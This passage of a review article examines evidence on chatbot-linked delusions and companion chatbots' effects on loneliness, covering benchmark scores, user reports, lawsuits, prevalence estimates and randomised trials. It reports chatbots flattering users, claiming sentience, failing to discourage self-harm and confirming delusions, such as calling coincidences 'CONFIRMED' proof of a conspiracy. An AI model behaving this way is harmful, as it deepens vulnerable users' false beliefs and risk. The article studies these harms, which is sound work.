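| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 0.0% |

Every model did better than the original chatbots, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. The researchers had selected passages in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt will often be better by chance. The original chatbots may also have had memories and instructions that the test left out. Newer models should therefore be compared with GPT-4o's second attempts, and GPT-5.4 did much better than those.

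Other companies' models improved less consistently. Newer or larger Gemini models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although larger Claude models did better on some other measures. Grok 4.20 improved least on the original transcripts. Moore and colleagues advise against ranking companies by these scores because the models came out at different times. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

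Conversation length still mattered. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This supports the idea that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards. But all these tests measure only the replies, not whether a better reply would have helped the person who received it.

### Reports from users and families

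The Human Line Project collects accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. In 95, people described their own experience, and the other 90 came from relatives, partners and friends. Pairs of raters with clinical experience found signs of delusion in 102 reports, but their agreement was only moderate because many accounts were short and the raters could not examine the people described.

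Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 of those 102 reports and beliefs about persecution in 35. Morrin and colleagues suggest that flattery by chatbots might explain the difference. The most common theme, in 47 reports, was that the AI was conscious. But the form for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had called the AI conscious, alive or real, which probably made this belief come up more often than others.

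The wording of the form also affects what the reports can show about earlier illness. People describing themselves mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 55% of reports, compared with 9% for people describing someone else, but the form for relatives did not ask about diagnoses. The overall figure of 32% is therefore weak evidence that most of these people had been healthy, and the true share with a previous diagnosis is probably closer to 55%.

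The consequences were often severe. More than half of the 185 reports described social isolation, a third described a relationship breaking down, and about a sixth described someone losing a job. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide. Only eight reports described a recovery, but the form collected no follow-up information, so others may have recovered later.

Of the 86 reports that dated the onset of harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, and ChatGPT also became able to draw on earlier chats. These changes may have contributed to the harm, but the reporting form only opened in August, when the press was covering such cases widely, and people tend to report recent events. More people were also using chatbots by then.

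### What the lawsuits allege

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT caused dependency, addiction, delusions and suicides. The better-known suits over the deaths of the teenagers Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer mainly concern suicide. In December, the attorneys general of 42 US states wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

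A legal complaint can contain long extracts from private conversations that researchers would not otherwise see. But the plaintiff's lawyers choose the extracts, and they have no reason to include passages in which the chatbot urged the user to rest or see a doctor. The UCSF patient's log contained both warnings and encouragement, and a reader who saw only the warnings or only the encouragement would badly misjudge it.

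According to Kirgis and colleagues, the companies generally say they are trying to curb such behaviour, while treating the worst cases as individual tragedies. A few weeks before the November suits, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" in ChatGPT. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, complained to Clegg that companies make such claims without letting outsiders test them. OpenAI had acknowledged in April that its update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, but a plaintiff must still show that this fault caused a particular person's delusion.

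### Whose cases get recorded

Doctors, researchers or lawyers learned of nearly all these people because something had gone badly wrong. Someone who spent a week convinced they had made a great discovery, then lost interest, has little reason to call a journalist or upload a chat log. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Their 19 cases therefore can't show how often intense chatbot use leads to harm.

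The logs also can't show which of the chatbot's habits are dangerous. Chatbots claimed to be sentient in 21.2% of their messages to these 19 people, but that wouldn't help explain the harm if they made the claim just as often to contented companion users. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same codes to equally long conversations with users who stayed well. Moore and colleagues had no such comparison group, and they warn that their codes also fit harmless conversations.

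Selection can hide cases as well. People who still believe a delusion usually don't think a chatbot has harmed them, so they don't volunteer. In the Human Line Project's reports, relatives and friends described a loss of insight more often than users did, by 38 percentage points.

The studies are also not fully independent. The Human Line Project, a support group, supplied the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed and some of the chat logs in the study of 19 users. *DelusionEval* reuses logs from that study, and Brooks helped its researchers to find participants. Where these sources agree, it is partly because they draw on members of the same group. The companies hold a far broader set of conversations. Moore and colleagues have asked them to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

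## How common are the episodes, and do chatbots cause them?

Researchers can't calculate a rate from case reports and chat logs. They have to count cases among a known number of people over a known period. The available estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to almost 1 in 1,000, largely because some count new cases in a year (incidence), some count everyone affected at a given time (prevalence), and some count conversations rather than people.

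### A survey of readers' friends

Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports a survey that the blog's author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, ran in August 2025. He asked readers to take part without telling them the subject, so that people with a story to tell would be no more likely to answer. The main question was whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

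Of the 4,156 people who answered, 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 people in this circle, or 623,400 in total, which gives about one case per 8,000 people. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

To check the method, he also asked how many people in the same circle had an identical twin or the name Michael. The survey results were within a tenth of a percentage point of the known rates (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, and 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels), which supports his guess about the size of the circle. But a friend's delusion can be easier to miss or misjudge than a friend's name.

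Respondents described 66 of the cases clearly enough for Alexander to classify them. Six did not seem psychotic at all, such as people who treated an AI as a romantic partner. He sorted the other 60 by the person's history and present state:

- 19 already had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another psychotic illness.
- 19 had some other major risk factor, such as use of drugs that can cause psychosis, or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
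- 16 had no known risk factor and had picked up strange ideas, but remained mostly normal.
- 6 had no known risk factor and now seemed fully psychotic.

If only the last six count as AI psychosis, the rate falls to a tenth of the looser figure, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. That estimate depends on six second-hand descriptions, and a respondent who mentioned no earlier illness may not have known of one. The rate per chatbot user would be higher, because many of the 623,400 people never use chatbots. But ChatGPT had been public for nearly three years, so some cases may have been more than a year old, which would lower the annual rate. Alexander offered his figures only as an order of magnitude, and he knew of no other attempt to estimate the rate at the time.

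### What the companies found in their own data

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave a much larger figure. The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the psychosis and mania rate to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people a week.

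ChatGPT did not necessarily make any of these people ill. The figure includes people who were ill before they used it, and probably many healthy people too. OpenAI explained that its detection system has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases. Its post gives no error rates, but an example with invented numbers shows how a very accurate system could produce the published figure from a much rarer condition. If 1 in 10,000 users were psychotic or manic, and the system caught 90% of them but also flagged 6 in every 10,000 healthy users, then among a million users it would flag 90 ill people and about 600 healthy ones. Together they would make up about 0.07% of users, and about seven in eight of them would be well.

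Anthropic's researchers counted conversations instead of users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from the ratings and from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

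About 1,140 conversations (0.076%) received the most serious rating for "reality distortion potential", which meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. In some, Claude told users over dozens of exchanges that ordinary coincidences proved a conspiracy against them, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it agreed that the user was a prophet or a god. Flattering agreement caused distortion much more often than made-up information did.

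Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think the true share is higher, since people often act on a belief without telling the chatbot. But many of these beliefs would not suggest psychosis. The most common distortions were about what another person was thinking or feeling, so a user who wrongly concluded that an ex-boyfriend still loved her could count. The raters also saw each conversation separately, so one person could be counted many times.

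Few of these users would have complained. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief were rated more favourably than average. Training on such ratings could therefore reward replies that encourage false beliefs. But when Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies, it neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies much.

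### Patients whose notes mention a chatbot

Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes how Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus searched the psychiatric service records of a Danish region of 1.4 million people. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings generated by ChatGPT, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read each of these notes and settled disagreements by discussion.

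They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions had worsened in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm were a concern in 6, and 5 with eating disorders had used a chatbot to fixate on calories. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The 11 patients with worse delusions are about 0.02% of the total. This figure is close to a minimum, because staff do not routinely ask patients about chatbots, as the Danish student's case showed. Østergaard told Aarhus University that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". The number of relevant notes rose over time, though he attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

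A similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee looked only at patients with psychosis. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a preprint, reports that 73 of them had notes about AI between December 2022 and April 2026. Three raters concluded that 28 of the 73 had AI psychosis. Most of these cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but more than half of the study period also fell after that date, and far more people were using chatbots by then.

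| Cases counted | Among | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People with signs of AI psychosis, loosely defined | Friends and relatives of blog readers, in a year | 0.01% |
| People newly and fully psychotic, with no known risk factor | Friends and relatives of blog readers, in a year | 0.001% |
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users, in a week | 0.07% |
| Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude conversations, in a week | 0.076% |
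| Conversations in which the user seemed to adopt a false belief | Claude conversations, in a week | 0.048% |
| Patients whom chatbot use may have harmed | Danish psychiatric patients, in almost three years | 0.07% |

The three figures close to 0.07% are shares of users, conversations and patients, measured over different periods. Their similarity is a coincidence, so none of them is evidence for the others.

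### How many people would fall ill anyway?

None of these counts shows whether chatbots cause psychosis, because some people would become psychotic while using chatbots even if chatbots had no effect. How many depends on the base rate. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of first diagnoses among people aged 18 to 64, mostly in Europe, and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (uncertainty range 22.0 to 31.7).

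ChatGPT has about a billion monthly users. At this rate, about 266,000 of them will have a first episode of psychosis each year even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Only a minority of users spend hours a day in conversation, but even if they make up just 1% of the total, about 2,660 of them would have a first episode each year by coincidence, far more cases than journalists have reported.

The true number may be higher, because many heavy users are at the age when psychosis tends to begin. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, which covered 17 areas in six countries, found that the rate of new cases was highest at ages 18 to 24 and reached 61 per 100,000 among men of that age. According to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use AI for mental health advice. People who are becoming psychotic or manic may also use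 chatbots more, since they often sleep badly and withdraw from others.

OpenAI's figure of 0.07% would not be surprising even if ChatGPT had never made anyone ill. Prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by how long a condition lasts. At the base rate of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, 0.07% of the population would have symptoms at any time if symptoms lasted an average of 2.6 years. Schizophrenia can last for decades, although treatment often controls it.

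To show an effect, researchers would need to find more cases than the base rate predicts. If Alexander's strict estimate is right and chatbots caused all of those cases, the yearly rate would rise from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, which is well within the margin of error. A better test would compare one population before and after chatbots became popular. The table shows how much the yearly number of first episodes would vary by chance in 95% of years, and how many extra cases the strict estimate implies.

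| Adults aged 18 to 64 | First episodes expected | Variation by chance | Extra cases at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 266 | ±32 | 10 |
| 10 million | 2,660 | ±101 | 100 |
| 100 million | 26,600 | ±320 | 1,000 |

Researchers could not detect the extra cases in a region of a million adults. They could in a country with 100 million, but only if nothing else changed the rate by about 4%. That condition is hard to meet, because the recorded rate depends heavily on how researchers find patients. Jongsma and colleagues estimated that for psychoses without a major disturbance of mood, studies based on population registers give rates nearly ten times as high as those from studies of patients making first contact with a service. A modest change in how hospitals record diagnoses could hide an effect of this size or create a false one.

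Large effects would be much easier to see. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. If daily use doubled a person's risk, first episodes would rise by a quarter, and even a region of a million adults would have about 66 extra cases a year. Neither the Danish nor the Vanderbilt search could reveal such a rise, because both counted notes that mention AI rather than everyone who fell ill.

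### Four explanations

An episode that begins during heavy chatbot use could be a coincidence. It could also be an existing illness whose delusions have taken on a new theme, an existing illness that the chatbot made worse, or an illness that the person would not otherwise have had. All four probably occur, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Given the base rate, it is practically certain that many episodes coincided with chatbot use by chance. Identifying them requires evidence about individual cases, which a chat log sometimes provides. If a user describes a fully formed delusion in the first message and the chatbot's replies don't change it, the chatbot is unlikely to have mattered. In the San Francisco case, by contrast, the log shows the belief growing while the chatbot encouraged it.

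The best evidence that AI has given delusions a new theme comes from patients who may never have used it. Of the 73 patients at Vanderbilt, 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with a chatbot. That is as many as the raters considered to have AI psychosis. Counting delusions that mention ChatGPT would therefore greatly exaggerate how many people it had affected. If a new theme were the only explanation, the content of delusions would change but the number of patients would not.

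The view that chatbots worsen existing problems has the most support from clinicians. The Vanderbilt researchers rated AI as an "amplifier" of distorted ideas in 64.3% of their 28 cases, more often than any other role. Nearly two thirds of the cases that Alexander could classify as psychotic or eccentric involved an earlier psychotic illness or another major risk factor. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot was one of several influences on the patient's behaviour, mental state and willingness to accept treatment, but not the primary cause.

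Chatbots do give replies that could reinforce psychotic beliefs. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* reports on a study that found ChatGPT often responds inappropriately to messages suggesting psychosis. But nobody can tell from a patient's notes how the illness would have developed without the chatbot. If chatbots mainly make existing illnesses worse, hospitals should see longer stays and more relapses, and a count of first episodes would miss most of the harm.

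The claim that chatbots cause new illness has the weakest support. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 60.7% were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than among the other patients with notes about AI. This might mean that chatbots can start an illness, or equally that people in the early stages, who have no diagnosis or treatment yet, are more likely to turn to a chatbot to make sense of what is happening to them. The people in Alexander's six cases may also have had a predisposition that nobody had noticed.

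Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at Michigan Medicine, points out that psychosis often starts after something upsetting happens to a vulnerable person, such as a break-up, a death or a first experience with a strong drug. If a chatbot can be such a trigger, some of those affected would have fallen ill later for another reason. Chatbots would then make these people ill earlier, and a rise in first episodes might partly reverse after a few years. A lasting rise would be better evidence that people were falling ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

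Alexander suspects that delusions can reinforce themselves in some people, as mania does in bipolar disorder. Lack of sleep is both a symptom of mania and a cause of it, so a few late nights can lead to an episode in which the person hardly sleeps at all. Similarly, a chatbot could persuade someone of an exciting idea, the excitement could keep them awake, and the lack of sleep could make further delusions more likely. If so, the chatbot would need to supply only the first idea to start an episode in someone already vulnerable, and it would be hard to say whether the illness was new or an existing one had worsened.

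Many of the people in the reports may have had no illness. Alexander's 16 eccentrics had acquired odd ideas but otherwise functioned normally. He compares them to a relative, a happily married retired businessman who has recently resumed work on his own quantum theory of evolution, apparently with the help of chatbots. Chatbots may make an eccentric hobby easier for people like him to pursue. These people would not appear in hospital statistics, though some might still lose money or friends.

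### Is it a moral panic?

Sceptics argue that AI psychosis is a moral panic, meaning public alarm far out of proportion to the harm. Among hundreds of millions of users, some are bound to have a breakdown, and journalists know that readers enjoy frightening stories about technology. Therapists who fear competition from chatbots and campaigners who want to slow AI down also have reasons to spread such stories.

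Alexander compares these episodes with QAnon, a conspiracy theory about powerful child abusers. It spread through social media, yet psychiatrists did not invent "social media psychosis" to explain it. A delusion is by definition not shared by the person's culture, so a thousand people who share a strange belief are conspiracy theorists, but they may look psychotic if each comes to a different belief after talking to a chatbot. He wonders whether this difference is real or an "accounting convention".

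The sceptics are right to distrust a count of press reports, since there would be alarming stories even if chatbots were harmless, but that doesn't show that every case is a coincidence. The Danish records end in June 2025, only weeks after the first widely read articles, so press coverage can't explain many of those 38 cases. OpenAI and Anthropic found worrying conversations in their own data, and neither company benefits from exaggerating them. The transcripts also show chatbots replying to users and confirming their delusions, which earlier technologies such as radio could not do.

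There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that chatbots are producing a wave of new psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. That is a fair judgement of what has been proved, but the evidence that chatbots make psychosis worse is already good enough for a doctor to act on. Østergaard advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots, and patients who follow this advice lose little if Østergaard is wrong.

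### The study that would decide the matter

The most direct test would be to assign people at random to a flattering chatbot or a more critical one, then compare how many become psychotic. No ethics committee would allow researchers to give people a product they expected to make some of them ill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk within a year, the trial would also need about 88,000 people in each group, or more than 40 million in each to detect one extra case per 100,000 people.

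A company could run something similar more ethically by releasing a version that it expects to be safer to a random half of users a few months early and comparing the two groups. It has enough users, but it lacks their medical records. Linking accounts to hospital data would require consent, and someone who believes that an intelligence agency is watching them through ChatGPT is unlikely to give it. The company could more easily publish how the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania changes after such a release. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If such replies were sustaining many episodes, the weekly share should have fallen afterwards, provided the company kept its detection method the same.

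Researchers could make a trial much smaller by recruiting people whom clinics already consider at high risk of psychosis. If, hypothetically, 10% of them became psychotic within a year with a safer chatbot and 15% with an ordinary one, the trial would need about 700 people in each group. But participants could secretly use other chatbots, and the result might not apply to people at ordinary risk. Petrova reports that Østergaard favours controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behaviour affects patients' symptoms, along with detailed interviews.

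Without random assignment, researchers have trouble telling whether chatbot use or psychosis came first. They could ask people newly diagnosed with psychosis, and healthy people of the same age, how much they had used chatbots beforehand. The patients would probably report more use, but psychosis often develops over months, and the extra use might be an early symptom. Dated chat logs could help settle the order if users and companies still had them. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study trends in conversations that users had rated. Distorting conversations became more common in that sample during 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a change in the chatbot, in its users, or in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

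At UCSF, Sarma and a colleague are studying patients' chat logs for signs that could predict a crisis. Sarma told López González that companies might use such signs to restrict access to a chatbot or, if the user is a child, to alert the parents.

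## Do companion chatbots leave people better or worse off?

Loneliness is far more common than psychosis, and a short questionnaire can measure it, so researchers have run experiments on companion chatbots and loneliness that would be impractical for delusions. In most of these experiments, people felt less lonely just after talking to a caring chatbot, but there is little sign that the improvement lasts.

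### How people become attached

Many people who have fallen in love with a chatbot say they were not looking for a partner. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 27,000 members. The posts were written between December 2024 and August 2025. In 10.2% of them, the writer described a relationship that began by accident, most often while using the chatbot for practical tasks. In 6.5%, the writer had set out to find a companion.

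The researchers conclude that such relationships rarely begin intentionally, but their figures don't support "rarely". Only 16.7% of the posts explained how the relationship began, and in about two fifths of those the writer had been looking for one. Members also have a reason to stress that they weren't looking for a relationship. Newcomers often introduce themselves by insisting that they have friends and a full life, because they expect others to think them desperate.

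Still, it is plausible that these relationships began by accident, because most members had not chosen a product designed for romance. More than a third of all posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, though Replika's users also have their own forum. One member had opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, began adding "please" and terms of endearment, and eventually gave the chatbot a name. Another had spent months working with a chatbot on poetry and other creative projects.

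Users also do much to shape the partner they fall in love with. Members advise each other to tell the chatbot when a reply sounds sterile and to praise it when the tone is right. Some ask it to describe its own style, then paste the description into the standing instructions for later chats. Because a language model continues in the tone of the conversation, a user who writes affectionately usually gets affectionate replies. A general assistant can therefore become a romantic partner even if nobody at the company designed it to be one.

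Understanding the technology does not necessarily prevent attachment to a chatbot. One forum member regularly asked a companion about the code and probabilities behind its replies, and said these talks had strengthened their feelings for it. The forum bans discussion of whether AI is conscious because the moderators think it derails conversation, so members who love a chatbot do not have to claim that it loves them back.

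About a quarter of these posts described a clear overall benefit, and 3.0% described overall harm. Emotional dependence or addiction came up in 9.5% and avoidance of human relationships in 4.3%. But happy stories are welcome on the forum, people whose relationships went badly may have left, and a second language model's classifications agreed only moderately with the first's. Many forum posts also aren't about the writer's own relationship. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) found that only 45% of 5,504 posts from eight companion forums concerned the writer's own bond with a bot, although the search terms favoured such posts.

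### What happens when researchers assign the chatbot

An experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning who gets a companion. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with another person. It did not change significantly with YouTube, and it rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who did nothing. Each group had only 37 to 58 people.

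A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested why the chatbot helped. The researchers gave the same language model three sets of instructions. As a caring companion, it reduced loneliness by 8.7 points in 15 minutes. As a formal assistant that offered no emotional response, it reduced loneliness by 2.1 points. A version limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no significant difference. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited version. The companion's manner therefore seems to matter more than the distraction it provides.

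People who answer questions about loneliness and then talk to a kind chatbot may guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues partly addressed this with another experiment that measured loneliness only after the chat, and they still found a benefit.

In their longest experiment, which lasted a week, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. The companion's users became 5.9 points less lonely during an average session. That is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores differ). After their sessions, they were also less lonely than the other group, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

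But the gap between the groups did not widen as the week went on. Loneliness also fell by about 1.4 points a day among people who never used the chatbot, perhaps because the daily questions made them feel cared for. If the researchers had followed only the chatbot's users from the first day to the last, they would have credited it with an improvement that was happening anyway.

Psychologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC) ran a two-week trial with more demanding comparisons. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes how 296 first-semester students either texted another first-year student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a short diary entry each day. They took a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*,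 loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

The researchers had designed Sam as an ideal supportive friend, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so coldness doesn't explain its lack of effect. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports Li's suggestion that people also need to give support, which students did more readily with a human partner. Another, simpler explanation is that the human pairs met in person at the start, as Metko notes in a summary of the trial, so each student gained an acquaintance on campus as well as someone to text. The trial shows that texting a new acquaintance eases loneliness more than texting a chatbot, but it doesn't show that texting a stranger would.

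The UBC trial had about 100 students in each group, so it could also have missed a small benefit from the chatbot. But other trials have not found a lasting benefit either. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people used a companion or played word games for 21 days, and the companion had no significant overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), and likewise detected no significant effects of either.

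### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

The most detailed trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship while trying to keep everything else the same. They found a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that accompanied joking, expressing feelings, claiming life experience and showing interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they made five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm. Participants could not easily talk a version out of its personality, which they might have been able to do if the researchers had used only written instructions.

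The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have a short conversation with one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people grew tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

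Participants were on average 6 points sadder when conversations with a warm version ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as their sense of being understood declined. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

By the end, 23% of participants showed this pattern, wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, but about a quarter would have done so if both ratings had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

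People who used the warm and cold versions ended the month with the same emotional health, and their social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small differences between the two groups. However, participants assigned to have personal conversations ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to talk about politics.

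This result could mean that personal conversations did harm or only that political ones did some good. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Emotional health had improved slightly among those who discussed politics and had not changed among those who discussed personal matters. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-conversation study and the month-long one. It suggests that the people who discussed personal matters were not harmed but missed a small benefit.

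A month of talking to a warm version of the chatbot also increased people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, but the belief that a chatbot is conscious is one of the most common themes in reports of delusions.

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
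| De Freitas and colleagues | 227 | 15 minutes | Another person, YouTube or nothing | Loneliness down 0.25 standard deviations, about the same as with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1,381 | 15 minutes | Formal or very limited chatbots | Loneliness fell more with the companion, by 0.38 and 0.50 standard deviations |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 | 7 days | Daily questions only | Down 0.20 standard deviations in each session, with no growing gap |
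| Li | 296 | 14 days | A fellow student or a diary | Down about 2%, the same as with a diary; 9% with a student |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 | 21 days | Word games | No significant overall effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder versions | Difference of 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health |

Fortune (2026) reports a loneliness researcher's warning that AI is about to deepen the loneliness epidemic. The warning draws on a UBC trial in which first-year students texted a supportive chatbot every day and became no less lonely. The UBC researchers caution that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

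### What happens over a year

In everyday life, people decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, who were questioned up to four times over a year. The survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or for advice on life decisions, and how lonely they felt.

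People whose social use of chatbots had increased tended to feel more emotionally isolated at the next survey. People who had become more isolated also tended to use chatbots more afterwards. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size.

The finding that chatbot use predicted later loneliness depends on a single question about emotional isolation. Folk and Dunn also used a broader and more stable measure of social connection. On that measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. Dunn expects any effect of chatbots to show up first in how isolated people feel and only later, if at all, in how they see their social lives as a whole. Dunn may be right, but the effect could also be a chance result, since it appeared on only one of the two measures.

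Many participants also dropped out. PsyPost reports that 979 of the 2,149 people completed all four surveys. Even with complete answers, the study could not show that the chatbots made anyone lonelier. For example, a woman who moves to a new city may talk to a chatbot more in the first few months and grow lonelier in the next few because she still hasn't made friends. Folk avoids calling the result a "spiral" for this reason, though he thinks it suggests a feedback loop.

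Researchers at Stanford suspect a similar loop in which people with few friends are more likely to use companions intensely, which leaves them with even less human contact. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes their evidence, which is also a correlation, so it can't show how much of the loneliness was there before people downloaded the app.

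### Why short and long studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from when researchers ask their questions. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt as soon as they had finished talking to the chatbot, while the UBC trial's main measure came after two weeks. In the short term, the UBC students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than other students did after writing in a diary, but their loneliness had barely changed after two weeks.

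A calculation with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. Suppose a chat reduces loneliness by 6 points and the relief lasts two hours. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the reduction is 0.75 points. A questionnaire the next morning would detect no reduction, even if a chat had brought the same relief every evening for a month.

The comparison group also matters. Sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier, so almost any pleasant activity would look good by comparison. Comparing a chatbot with a diary is a harder test, and comparing it with a new acquaintance is harder still. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots mainly with other chatbots, which works well for studying the effects of warmth but poorly for finding out whether people should use a chatbot at all.

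The studies also involve different amounts of use. Trial participants who use a companion for 15 minutes a day still have plenty of time for their friends. Someone who spends every evening with one may stop calling friends, and this kind of harm would not appear in any of the trials in the table. Surveys of ordinary users include people like this, but can't separate the effects of heavy use from its causes. The evidence that companions do lasting harm is therefore weakest for heavy users, the group there is most reason to worry about.

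Dunn, who worked on both the UBC trial and the year-long survey, compares chatbots to potato chips. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says a starving person should eat chips if nothing else is available, but chips should not replace better food. The comparison fits the evidence of brief relief, but it assumes the user would otherwise have had something better, and some people would not.

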